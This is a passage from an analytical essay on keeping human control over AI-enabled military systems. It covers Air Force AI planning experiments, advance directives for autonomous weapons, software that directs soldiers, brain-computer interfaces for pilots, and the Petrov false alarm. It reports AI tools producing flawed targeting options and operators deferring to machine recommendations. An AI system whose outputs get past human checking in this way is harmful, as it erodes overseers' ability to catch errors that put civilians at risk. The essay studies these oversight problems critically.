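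Henley and Claude also described the quality of the software's options differently. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Claude stressed that some of the options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software had matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to allow for such things. Both accounts can be true, since people also propose plans that fail. But an option like this one doesn't look absurd, so an officer has to know the weapon and think of the weather to catch the mistake.

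In the third experiment, in September 2025, seven teams built software to generate whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with the refuelling, jamming and intelligence support it would need. American, Canadian and British operators worked on the same kind of problem. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the operators typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were valid.

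That compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Ohlund himself gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems under stress, with about 20 pages of briefing to absorb beforehand. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97 per cent result had reworked every spreadsheet and translated every narrative in the briefing into a form its software could use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

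Even with those caveats, the result counts against the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 division of labour, which gave people the job of adapting to new situations because the ministry thought them far better at it than machines. In Las Vegas the unfamiliar problems overwhelmed the people, who forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best software retained all of it. The ministry did limit its advice to software built for narrow tasks, and it expected machines to help people at first, then work in parallel with them, and eventually replace them. Anyone who assigns work by comparing strengths will have to redo the comparison as the software improves.

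In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three tasks into one sequence, in which software recommended actions against a target, ranked weapons for each action and added the support each would need. Six companies and a military team again supplied the tools. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for each tasking a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the software. This is one team's account, and the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed a significant acceleration.

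The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026) describes another two-week experiment, held in July, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. The research laboratory's lead for the event said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's mental resources, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. This matters for control because a less burdened operator could notice more, but the lead did not say how much capacity the software had freed or what the operators did with it.

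### Fast advice and fast enemies

The main objection to this approach is that faster recommendations may leave the operator approving options she cannot check. One person checking all 6,000 options from a single tool in the second experiment would have had 0.6 seconds for each, less than the pilot has in her cockpit. At 70 per cent validity, 1,800 of those options would have been faulty, with mistakes as easy to miss as the mismatch between the infrared weapon and the cloud.

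Defenders of the approach can answer that nobody has to check 6,000 options. Ohlund describes the tools as a way to explore many courses of action, of which commanders carry out only a few, so the operator needs to examine only those few. The software also frees up time to examine them. If it takes eight seconds to produce a plan that would have taken people 16 minutes, an officer could spend nearly all of the 16 minutes looking for flaws and still finish as early as before. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, used the software this way. She told Henley that some of its answers were "about 80% solutions", a foundation to build on.

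The reply depends on operators keeping the time the software saves. Sochia's team used the saved time to complete four or five more taskings, so each one received at most about twelve minutes of the team's attention, down from almost an hour. If the software took over only the drudgery, the officers may still have judged each tasking as carefully as before. The Air Force's accounts of the 2025 experiments report the speed, number and validity of options, but not how often operators caught a bad one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that software speeds up planning, but weak evidence that people remain in control of it. A future experiment could test their control by planting faulty options among the good ones and counting how many the operators approved.

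Limiting the machine's pace would protect the operator's checking time, but the other half of the objection is that a slowed machine may lose to a faster enemy. The UK Ministry of Defence counts tempo among the chief advantages of these systems and thinks the benefits of acting first may be considerable. If an opponent's drones fire as soon as they recognise a target, a pilot whose drones must wait twenty seconds for her to check may lose them, or be shot down herself.

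Designers can reduce the conflict between speed and human control by slowing only some actions. Drones could dodge missiles, jam radars and hold formation at full speed, and wait for the pilot only when a proposed target might be civilian. The wait often makes little difference. An object at airliner speed covers about five kilometres in twenty seconds, which matters far less at a range of a hundred kilometres than at ten. The ministry also points out that a force which identifies its opponent quickly need not strike at once, since striking early can expose it before it has a decisive advantage.

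A better display or a twenty-second pause can't help a warship's crew when a missile is seconds away. If their gun had to wait for approval, the missile could sink the ship before the gun fired. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the gun may shoot at.

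## The case for deciding in advance and leaving the moment to machines

Some military writers and philosophers think much of war will come to work like the ship's gun, with people setting the rules and machines applying them. If they are right, there is little point in making the pilot think faster. No drug or implant would make her fast enough, and people would have made the important decisions before the drones found their targets.

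Adams (2001), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, gave an early version of this forecast in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*. He thought that war was leaving "human space", the part of the world that people can see and hear. Soldiers with gunpowder weapons still fired at enemies they could see, but radar let crews fire at marks on a screen, and the Phalanx gun could find, assess and shoot at a target by itself. Adams expected weapons to become so fast, small and numerous that people could not direct them, and those in charge would have only nominal control. Aviation Week quoted him in December 2001, in an article that I. M. Esperto copied to a pilots' forum, as predicting that weapons already in development would work "increasingly without meaningful human intervention".

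Adams also cited a US Senate committee's targets from 2000, which called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The United States met neither target. This is stronger evidence against the committee's timetable than against Adams's main claim, which was about speed and complexity. Others still make that claim. Zweibelson (2023) suggests that advanced machines may sideline both decision makers and operators.

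Adams's title refers to decline, but more recent authors argue that people can give up control of the moment of attack and still control the weapon.

### Limits in place of approval

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends this position in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. The group Article 36, among others, demands human control over each attack, and Wood objects that this standard is a ban in disguise. It would forbid missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, and cyber defences that have to act before anyone could approve them. It would even cast doubt on ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions where each one lands.

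Wood borrows a distinction that Sean Welsh drew in The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. People define the weapon's rules in the *policy loop*, and the weapon mechanically follows them in the *firing loop*. Wood thinks that human control depends on the policy loop.

Commanders can limit what a weapon can do in several ways. The simplest is to limit the hardware, since a drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. They can also restrict where and when the weapon may attack, and have it switch itself off afterwards. And they can set the conditions for recognising a target, such as which sensors must give matching results, the minimum confidence score the software must reach, and which markings rule out an attack.

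Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or tractors. A commander who knows this might keep it away from farmland and building sites, or release it at night, when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks are still deployed. Adding a camera would help in places with both tanks and farm or construction vehicles. On soft ground, where even a tank causes little vibration, the commander might switch off the vibration sensor so that the weapon could still identify targets.

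The same method would change the pilot's job, because she would not approve any attacks. Before take-off, her commander could authorise the five drones to attack by themselves for twenty minutes, only inside airspace closed to civil flights and only against aircraft whose radar signals match those of a known enemy fighter. The drones could search airspace where airliners fly, but not attack there.

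Wood calls a weapon used in this way a *will-extending* system, because it carries out what its user has already decided. He contrasts it with *will-offloading* systems, which lead people to hand over the decision. His main example is software that recommends targets. People tend to defer to automated recommendations (automation bias), and the recommendation arrives before they have formed a view, so it shapes everything they think afterwards. On this account, the pilot who approves a target every two seconds may have less control than a commander whose drones attack with nobody watching. Augmenting operators would then be an attempt to preserve an arrangement that puts the human decision in the wrong place.

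The argument is persuasive about where people can think best, but it relies on an undemanding idea of control. Wood writes that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful human control over it but is using it negligently. If that counts, showing that a weapon is under control does little to establish whether anyone should use it. Wood accepts this and makes no general case for such weapons. He assumes that commanders act in good faith and know the weapon's limits, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

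Whether deciding in advance counts as extending or offloading also depends on how the commander works. If she asks a program which area, hours and sensor settings to choose, and signs what it suggests, she has offloaded the decision a day early. Unlike the pilot, she has time to question the program's advice, but the method doesn't require her to.

### Devitt's advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a procedure that makes commanders use that time. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, observes that training can speed up practised reactions but not careful deliberation. She therefore proposes that commanders deliberate earlier and record their deliberation in an *advance control directive*. She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

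A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They would run the weapon through many simulated situations at a pace that people can follow. They would slow the simulation of a fast system, such as a cyber defence, enough to examine each step. They would speed it up for a slow system, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, because people lose focus over weeks in which almost nothing happens. The team would then write down what the machine may and must not do, and what should trigger each action.

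The document would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's aims and attitude to risk. It would divide responsibility for the machine's functions between the manufacturer and the commander, and require the machine to keep records for later review. Devitt wants it to cover inaction too. If an unmanned vessel passes a stranded boat, the commander should already have decided whether it stops to help, which would give away its position.

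Devitt also draws on medicine to explain how much weight a signature should carry. A patient's directive can be challenged if doctors misled her or told her too little, and it carries more weight after repeated conversations with experts than after one. Similarly, a commander who was given facts selected to suit someone else's agenda could not bear moral responsibility for what the weapon did.

The medical precedent is also discouraging. Patients began writing care directives in the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding. Devitt cites Morrison (2020) for extensive evidence that the directives have no demonstrated link to the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some groups, such as people with dementia. Illness changes quickly near the end of life, and few conversations about care are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. Devitt replies that a commander can restrict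 a machine to functions people can plan for, and that the machine won't revise the agreement.

The two documents also differ in whom they affect, since patients make decisions about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive mostly puts other people at risk. Devitt considers a version of this objection and answers that commanders could also face legal consequences and lasting moral distress. Those risks give commanders a reason to take the directive seriously. But a patient's directive gets its authority from the patient's consent, and the civilians in the area have not consented to the commander's directive.

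### Who decided what on a ship

Suppose a frigate is escorting tankers through a strait. Before going to bed, the captain authorises the ship's gun to fire without approval from 02:00 to 06:00, while the ship is in a marked stretch of water. The gun may fire at any object flying below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres a second, and on a course that will take it within 300 metres of the ship. These limits exclude airliners, which fly too high, and civilian helicopters and light aircraft, which fly too slowly. The captain also forbids fire towards the stern, because the ship's own helicopter will return from that direction.

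At 03:12 the radar detects two objects that fit the description. The gun shoots down the nearer one, then the other.

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To let the gun fire without approval | The captain, the evening before |
| The area, the hours and the class of target | The captain, with her legal adviser and weapons officer |
| To accept the risk that a friendly jet might fly low and fast towards the ship | The captain, if anybody thought of it |
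| How the radar estimates height and speed, and how much error is tolerable | The engineers and the officials who accepted the gun, years before |
| To shoot at the nearer object first | The engineers, who wrote a rule for ranking targets |
| That these two objects were missiles | Nobody |
| That 03:12 was the time to fire | Nobody |
| That no fishing boat lay where the shells would fall | Nobody |

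Wood would not be troubled that nobody judged the two objects or chose the time. He compares such a weapon to a thermostat, whose user controls the heating by setting the temperature, without deciding when it comes on. In the same way, the captain's rule covered both the judgment of the objects and the timing.

The fishing boat is a different matter because the rule left it out. The captain could have allowed fire only over water that the ship's surface radar showed to be clear. If she never considered nearby boats and the shells killed a fisherman, investigators could identify the missing rule and the person who should have written it. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler also argues from naval custom that commanders may delegate the execution of an attack and remain responsible for it. A captain whose ship collides through negligence loses her command even if she was asleep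 in her cabin, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her.

The captain could instead have posted a sailor with a button to stop the gun. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that a person with seconds to veto an attack will suppress doubts and look only at the evidence in front of him. Its example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in the Iraq war, killing three airmen. Wood and the committee agree that a hurried veto is a poor safeguard, but he concludes that people should decide earlier, while the committee concludes that weapons which select and attack targets by themselves are unacceptable.

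Amoroso and Tamburrini list the three main objections to such weapons: they could not obey the laws of war, nobody would be accountable for them, and killing by machine violates human dignity. These objections apply only weakly to the frigate's gun. It shoots at missiles, which have nobody on board, and the sea around it contains few civilians, although the fishing boat shows that even a few can matter. All three objections would apply fully to a weapon that hunts soldiers in a town. A directive would mainly address the accountability objection.

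### Machines that direct people

Wood and Devitt keep a person in charge but have her decide earlier. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect software to take over some of the directing as well.

Sparrow and Henschke are responding to Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who compared good human–machine teams to a centaur, with a human head directing a horse's body. Scharre's example was a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. It can work without supervision, but American doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to avoid hitting friendly forces. Sparrow and Henschke think many future teams will look more like a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, because software will decide what needs doing and people will do it.

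Sparrow and Henschke expect computers to direct human fighters on land and at sea, because artificial intelligence is advancing faster than robotics. Software can already combine reports from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to find enemy forces almost immediately, which people cannot always do. Robots still struggle with mud, snow, stairs and unfamiliar objects. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way: algorithms direct workers to the items they must fetch, and the workers do the lifting. On a ship, a computer could choose the route and rank targets while sailors load the weapons and repair the engines. Sparrow and Henschke add that commanders may sometimes have a moral duty to accept this arrangement, because at high speed, putting a machine in charge could prevent deaths from friendly fire.

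The US Air Force's planning experiments, in which software produced better plans than officers facing unfamiliar problems, fit the first half of this argument. The second half depends on robots continuing to lag behind. Software can also give orders more easily in the warehouse, where nobody is trying to deceive it. Sparrow and Henschke accept that software may handle ethical judgments in war poorly, but think the context often makes these judgments manageable, as when every enemy submarine or tank in a battle is a legitimate target.

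If they are right, armed forces that want to enhance people should concentrate on the body. Strength, stamina, dexterity and quick recovery from injury would still be useful to a soldier who took orders from a computer, but faster reasoning would matter much less. Pilots would be especially poor candidates for enhancement, because aircraft may eventually not need them at all. Sparrow and Henschke point out that robots do best in the air, where there are few obstacles and no objects to handle.

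This is hard to reconcile with Wood's view, even though both approaches reduce the need for quick thinking in combat. Wood uses the same image to warn that people who defer to a machine's recommendations have become minotaurs and no longer have meaningful control. A commander could combine the two approaches by setting the software's aims and limits beforehand and letting it direct the soldiers within those limits. She would then have to foresee how the soldiers would carry out the software's orders as well as how the weapons would behave.

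### When the surroundings change

All advance decisions share one weakness. The commander bases them on how she expects a place to be, and the place may change before the weapon acts.

Wood replies that this is true of every weapon. A civilian can step into the path of a bullet after the soldier has fired, and nobody concludes that the soldier had no control of the rifle. People control what they set in motion, but never the whole outcome. He adds that a longer gap between release and impact requires more extensive precautions.

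The longer a weapon operates after launch, the more likely civilians are to enter the area after the commander has decided to use it. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive independently at a steady average rate of one every ten hours. If the rate is *r* an hour, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rt*). That chance is about 1 in 600 during an artillery shell's one-minute flight and 45 per cent while a weapon circles for six hours. To keep it below 1 per cent, the commander would have to limit the weapon to about six minutes. The weapon would not hit most of the vehicles that arrive, because it would recognise them as something other than a tank. Still, the comparison with a bullet becomes weak once a weapon waits for hours.

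A commander can plan around such a risk only if she knows the rate, and fighting tends to change it. A road that was empty all week may fill with refugees an hour after shelling starts. Devitt proposes that the machine compare what its sensors detect with the conditions described in the directive. If the two differ too much, the directive could require the machine to stop. This would work well for changes that somebody listed, such as heavy traffic on a road. Recognising that an unlisted change matters is much harder, and Devitt acknowledges that some researchers think the problem may have no general solution. Her example is a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard wheels.

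Filler describes a less obvious version of the same failure. Engineers train a program in cities to recognise hostile behaviour, and a force then uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary farm life. The program works as designed. Filler blames the commander who relied on its certification, and he would allow commanders to delegate an attack only if they can explain when the system is reliable and when it isn't.

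These replies do more to establish who is responsible than to protect the people in the area. Being able to clearly blame a commander may make the next one more careful, but it doesn't stop a weapon already in the air. To protect those people, the commander has to set limits so tight that the weapon will often miss real targets, and an armed force in danger of losing a battle will want to loosen them.

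Handling some surprises also requires a person to disobey the plan. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where British troops nearly met disaster because their orders were too detailed. Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe his computer's missile warning is a more serious case, since no directive would have told him to ignore it. Advance delegation therefore suits the ship's gun much better than a nuclear force. If the gun fires at a false echo over empty water, the navy loses some ammunition, whereas a delay of a few seconds could lose the ship. In Petrov's case, acting on a false alarm could have started a nuclear war, and waiting would have done much less harm.

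### What would be left to enhance

If commanders made most decisions in advance, armed forces would value different mental abilities. Devitt reviews the qualities that Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, wanted in a commander. Commanders who write directives far from the fighting don't need courage under fire, and they need less endurance and self-control in a crisis. They still need the courage to accept responsibility and the judgment to handle doubtful information. They also need patience for long hours in simulation, attention to detail, and skill at reasoning about probabilities and imagined situations.

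Training can improve several of these. Devitt cites research by Rydmark and colleagues which found that people who practised handling uncertain information without time pressure later made faster decisions when time was short. A planner can also sleep on a question or ask a colleague to look for mistakes, which are cheaper and safer ways to improve thinking than a drug or an implant. A planner with a week to spare hardly needs speed, which is what the pilot lacks most. A drug that sped up the planner's reactions but made their thinking less flexible could make the directive worse.

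But planners won't always have a week. If an enemy starts using a new decoy in the morning, staff may have to rewrite the weapons' limits by the afternoon, after a night without sleep. A stimulant could help them somewhat, because they would have hours to use the extra alertness and could check one another's work. The same would be true of the officer who has to decide, when the captain's authorisation runs out at 06:00, whether conditions in the strait still justify extending it for another four hours.

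## The case that augmentation weakens human control

Some critics argue that even an interface that works as intended could leave the operator with less control than she had before. Enemark makes this argument about the pilot and her drones.

Air forces call such drones *loyal wingmen*, after the pilot who flies beside a leader and defers to the leader's decisions. Their advantage over a Reaper is that the person in charge is close by. A Reaper's crew may sit on another continent, and the satellite link delays what they see and do by a few seconds. A pilot flying near her drones gets their pictures sooner, over a link that is harder for an enemy to jam. Enemark thinks this could help protect civilians, because the pilot has slightly longer to divert a missile if a civilian walks into the target area after launch.

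The drones' software worries him more. The US Air Force has already flown the Valkyrie, a drone that can carry two small bombs. A program called Skyborg controls many of its functions. In 2022 a vice-president of the arms manufacturer Raytheon suggested that pilots might one day send armed drones close to an enemy position and "have them just fire at will".

### Enemark's three options

Enemark considers three ways of dealing with drones that outpace their pilot. An air force could give up human control, which he thinks would sometimes be militarily dangerous as well as ethically unacceptable. It could slow the software down, but this might conflict with the need to act before the enemy does. Or it could improve the pilot. He doubts that drugs would be enough, since they take time to work and mainly keep her alert. She also needs to exchange information quickly with the drones, which leaves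 a brain–computer interface as the remaining option.

He grants that the interface might save lives. Brain signals are faster than body movements, so a pilot who realised that a drone was about to attack an airliner might stop the missile sooner by thought than by reaching for a switch.

He rejects the interface anyway, mainly because of what it might do to her judgement. It would also send the drone's data into her brain. When she reads "hostile" on a screen, she knows that a program produced the label and that she can disagree with it. If the same assessment went straight to her brain, she might experience it as her own conclusion, and overriding it would then make no sense to her. Automation bias would get worse, and she would follow the software, like Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur.

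His other reason concerns pilots who are shot down. The law of war protects prisoners because they have stopped fighting, but a pilot with an implant might still be able to direct a nearby drone. If her captors could not jam the signal, they might still consider her a threat and kill her or force her to have the implant surgically removed. They might also kill other captured pilots merely because they suspected them of having implants.

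The danger to prisoners arises only if the prisoner has an implant, a drone is within range and the captor can't block the link. An air force could design the implant to work only through equipment in the cockpit, but this would protect a prisoner only if her captors believed the implant was limited in this way. The danger is a drawback of the interface, but it doesn't show that the pilot would have less control over her drones.

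Enemark's argument about judgement is relevant to control, but it is a prediction about how people would experience a device that nobody has built, and he cites no experiment to support it. He says the risk exists whether or not the device is implanted. However, the process he describes depends on information entering the brain. If an interface only read the pilot's commands, the drone's report would stay on her screen, and she could still tell that it came from the drone. Such an interface would be safer, but it would save her little more than the time it takes to press a control.

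A designer could try to make a two-way interface safer by sending the drone's messages as a sensation, such as a tap on the arm, that the pilot would not mistake for a thought. But the pilot would then have to work out what each tap meant, which would use up some of the time the interface had saved.

Enemark concludes that pilots should remain able to control loyal wingmen without this kind of augmentation. In practice, an air force would have to slow the drones, restrict them or keep them out of some fights. He objected earlier that slowing the software could put a force at a disadvantage, and he doesn't explain how the force should cope with that.

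### Noll's dilemma

The pilot in Enemark's example could confuse her own judgement with the machine's. Noll (2014), in *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, considers a more extreme case, in which a weapon fires before its operator has formed a judgement.

Noll, a professor of international law at Lund University, starts from the claim that people can detect and classify a target in an image within 200 milliseconds, before they are aware of seeing it. An operator could watch a drone's video while wearing electrodes, and a computer could open fire as soon as it detected her brain's response. Engineers call this kind of interface *reactive* because it reads the brain's response to something instead of a deliberate command. Noll calls a weapon that uses brain activity in this way, without conscious thought before an attack, a *neuroweapon*.

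The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. To apply the proportionality rule, someone has to imagine the harm an attack would do and weigh it against an advantage of a completely different kind. Noll finds it hard to see how anyone could do this unconsciously in a fifth of a second. He concludes that operators of neuroweapons could not apply the law unless a superior reviewed every target before the weapon fired. But a thorough review would use up the time the technology saved.

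Suppose again that a proper check takes 20 seconds. A weapon that fires on the operator's 0.2-second response saves 19.8 seconds by skipping the check. If a superior then does the check, the process takes 20.2 seconds, slightly longer than if the operator had done it herself.

Noll also doubts that the superior would be willing to overrule the system, because she would believe that neuroscience had given her an objective description of the target and would know that every second she spent thinking made the weapon less competitive. The problem gets worse if several people supply the signals, because no single person would then both see the target and judge it. Noll describes an experiment, supported by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which pooling several people's brain signals detected targets better than using one person's.

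Noll notes that someone who believes the mind is simply the brain could disagree with him and say that the interface brings perception and decision closer together, because it acts on what the brain has recognised before other thoughts interfere. He rejects this because he thinks that applying the law depends on language, including conversations between commanders and their legal advisers. His philosophical case for this is contestable, but a simpler answer is that an operator whose brain recognises a military lorry in a fifth of a second hasn't, in that time, estimated how many people live in the house next to it or decided whether their deaths would be excessive.

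In 2014 Noll could describe people as much faster than computers at detecting targets in images. Software can now label objects almost instantly, so armed forces have less reason to use a person's brain as a fast detector. His dilemma still applies to any system that saves time by leaving out the judgement the law requires, but not to time saved elsewhere. If an interface cut two seconds from the time the pilot spends reading her display and pressing controls, she could still spend the full twenty seconds on the check and finish two seconds earlier.

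### Faster nuclear decisions

In their 2022 article for the Arms Control Association, *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, Marina Favaro and Elke Schwarz ask how much saving a few seconds would matter in a nuclear crisis. They use the United States as their example because it is more open about its procedures than other nuclear states. A president who is considering a nuclear strike first confers briefly with advisers. If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon authenticates the order and sends it in code to the launch crews, who compare it with sealed codes. The crews can launch a land-based missile within five minutes of the president's decision and a submarine's missile within fifteen.

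Favaro and Schwarz imagine brain–computer interfaces at three points in this process:

- *Advisers.* The president sends data straight to the brains of the military advisers, and the senior commander receives recommendations from an AI system that compares many possible scenarios. The advisers have more information, but no guarantee that it is accurate. If they defer to the software, there is little point in consulting them, and the pressure to act on its advice could leave less time for calming the crisis.
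- *Launch crews.* Interfaces link the crews to one another and to the network that carries the launch codes. They carry out the order sooner, and so have less time to notice that it rests on a mistake.
- *Early warning.* The officer who watches for enemy missiles receives the alarm directly in his brain. Favaro and Schwarz doubt that he would have the time, or even the impulse, to question it.

These arguments assume that people would use the saved time to act earlier. In principle, an armed force could use it to decide later instead. Suppose enemy missiles will land in 25 minutes and the crews need five minutes to launch. A president who wants to launch before the missiles land has to decide by the twentieth minute. If the interfaces cut the crews' part to two minutes, the president could wait until the twenty-third, and might learn in those extra three minutes that the alarm was false.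 But the crews would have three fewer minutes to discover a faulty order.

The pilot is less likely than the president to keep the time she saves. The president's deadline depends on how fast the enemy's missiles fly, but the pilot's pace depends largely on how many drones her commanders give her. If an interface halved the time she needs to check a target, they could let her check each one twice as carefully or give her ten drones. In the US Air Force's planning experiments, one team used the time saved by software to complete more taskings.

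### The Petrov incident

The example of the early-warning officer comes from a real false alarm on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a time of high tension, with the United States preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

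The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then several more a few minutes later, five in all. "The siren howled, but I just sat there for a few seconds", Petrov later told the BBC, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017). A large red screen in front of him showed the word "launch". His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite pictures showed no sign of a launch.

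Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He did not think the United States would attack without warning. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles", he told The Washington Post, in an account held by the National Security Archive. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had given false alarms before. Ground radar, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He could not be sure until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and none had. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles, and a commission found that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

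Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the computer automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, and that Petrov then reported that he believed it was false. In some other versions of the story, Petrov saved the world by not telling his superiors about the alarm.

Podvig also thinks the danger has been somewhat exaggerated. Favaro and Schwarz write that Soviet doctrine required full retaliation as soon as officers reported an attack, but according to Podvig, the Soviet Union planned to wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. In response to an alarm alone, its leaders could at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order later. Podvig notes that at least three higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm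 (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2022), and he thinks they would have recognised the mistake without Petrov. He still credits Petrov with courage, because the system's designers were proud that computers made the assessment instead of people.

The incident is therefore weak evidence that one man's hesitation prevented a nuclear war, but better evidence that a person can notice an error using knowledge the computer doesn't have. The risk would also be greater in a country that might launch its missiles in response to a warning. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project says that the US system allows this, and Russian doctrine has mentioned the option since 2020, although Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to keep an attacker guessing.

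Favaro and Schwarz imagine the alarm going directly into the brains of Petrov and other officers. Petrov would have had just as much time, because that was set by how long a missile takes to arrive. But he might have found it harder to treat the warning as the output of a new and unreliable machine. This worry depends on the same untested prediction as Enemark's.

Linking the other officers to the same system would be dangerous even if each could still tell their own thoughts from the computer's. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. Separate checks are valuable because people seldom all make the same error. If four command centres each had a one in ten chance of believing a false alarm, and judged it independently, all four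 would believe it only once in 10,000 false alarms. If they all received the same persuasive signal and reacted in the same way, the chance of all four believing it could approach one in ten.

### Sensors for tired crews

Favaro and Schwarz support some other forms of augmentation. Missile crews work in isolation and confinement, with very little to do. During long alerts they have reported hallucinations, poor balance, slow movements and a loss of vigilance. Wearable sensors could detect such signs early enough for a commander to send the person to rest, which would make an accidental nuclear war less likely. Biological data could also help armed forces choose people suited to command.

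Such sensors put nothing into the crew's minds and don't speed up a launch. Much depends on who takes over when they detect a problem. Enemark cites a report that the helmet planned for Tempest, a fighter that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, would detect an overwhelmed or unconscious pilot so that artificial intelligence could take over. For a missile crew, the replacement should be a rested person. Petrov was probably under severe stress when he correctly doubted the missile warning, and a system that responded by handing his job to the computer would have removed him from the decision.

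### Which kinds of augmentation the objections apply to

Most of these objections concern brain–computer interfaces. They apply much less to the drugs and electrical stimulation that armed forces have already tried.

| Objection | Interface that sends information into the brain | Interface that only reads the brain | Drugs and electrical stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can't tell her judgement from the machine's | Applies | Doesn't apply in the way Enemark describes | Doesn't apply |
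| Captors treat a prisoner as a threat | Applies to implants | Applies to implants | Doesn't apply |
| Legal review uses up the time saved | Applies if the weapon fires before she has judged | Applies if the weapon fires before she has judged | Doesn't apply |
| Errors reach the launch crews faster | Applies | Applies if it speeds up the launch | Hardly applies |

Electrical stimulation and drugs do not give a pilot the drone's assessment of a target, but a drug may affect her responsibility in another way. Enemark cites the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, who argued that some performance-enhancing drugs might cause dissociation, so soldiers could commit atrocities without being fully aware of what they were doing. A pilot in that state would have lost some of her own judgement.

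### The reply from supporters of interfaces

Supporters of brain–computer interfaces answer that people will lose control without them. Binnendijk and colleagues suggest that an interface could become the only way for people to keep pace with machines in war, and Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle expect one to help keep a responsible person in the loop. On their view, the right comparison for a pilot who uses an interface is a pilot who approves whatever the screen shows because she can't keep up, rather than one who has time to think.

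Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, offers a more cautious defence. She values gut feelings like Petrov's but thinks relying on them alone is risky. An interface could supply the data an officer needs to test a hunch in time. It might have shown Petrov the satellite pictures and radar readings together, so that he could reject the alarm with more confidence. Afina insists that users must always be able to override the system, and suggests that a built-in fail-safe could give them more control over urgent decisions than they have now. Her example is a missile alert in which the software proposes a response and the user decides in time whether to carry it out.

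A fail-safe would deal with many ordinary faults, such as a program that recommends an attack the pilot can see is wrong. But it depends on the pilot noticing the fault, and Enemark fears that she would not. Afina accepts that scientists would first have to understand the connection between brain and machine much better than they do today. Until then, an air force could have a second person, without an interface, check the pilot's decisions. That person would have to read the evidence from a screen and take as long to judge it as any pilot does now, which brings back Noll's dilemma.

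## How much time operators have and how much augmentation could save

The value of making an operator faster depends on how much time she has and what she does with it. A warship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile. Staff who approve targets usually have longer, but may have thousands to get through. People defending a computer network may face software that acts several times a second. In one driving experiment, reading drivers' brain and muscle signals saved about an eighth of a second, which would hardly matter in most of these cases.

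### Missiles, target lists and networks

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 1,000 metres a second, five metres above the waves. A radar 25 metres above the water can't detect it until it comes over the horizon about 30 kilometres away, which leaves about 30 seconds before impact. The crew has less time than that to decide what to do, because their own weapon needs time to reach the missile.

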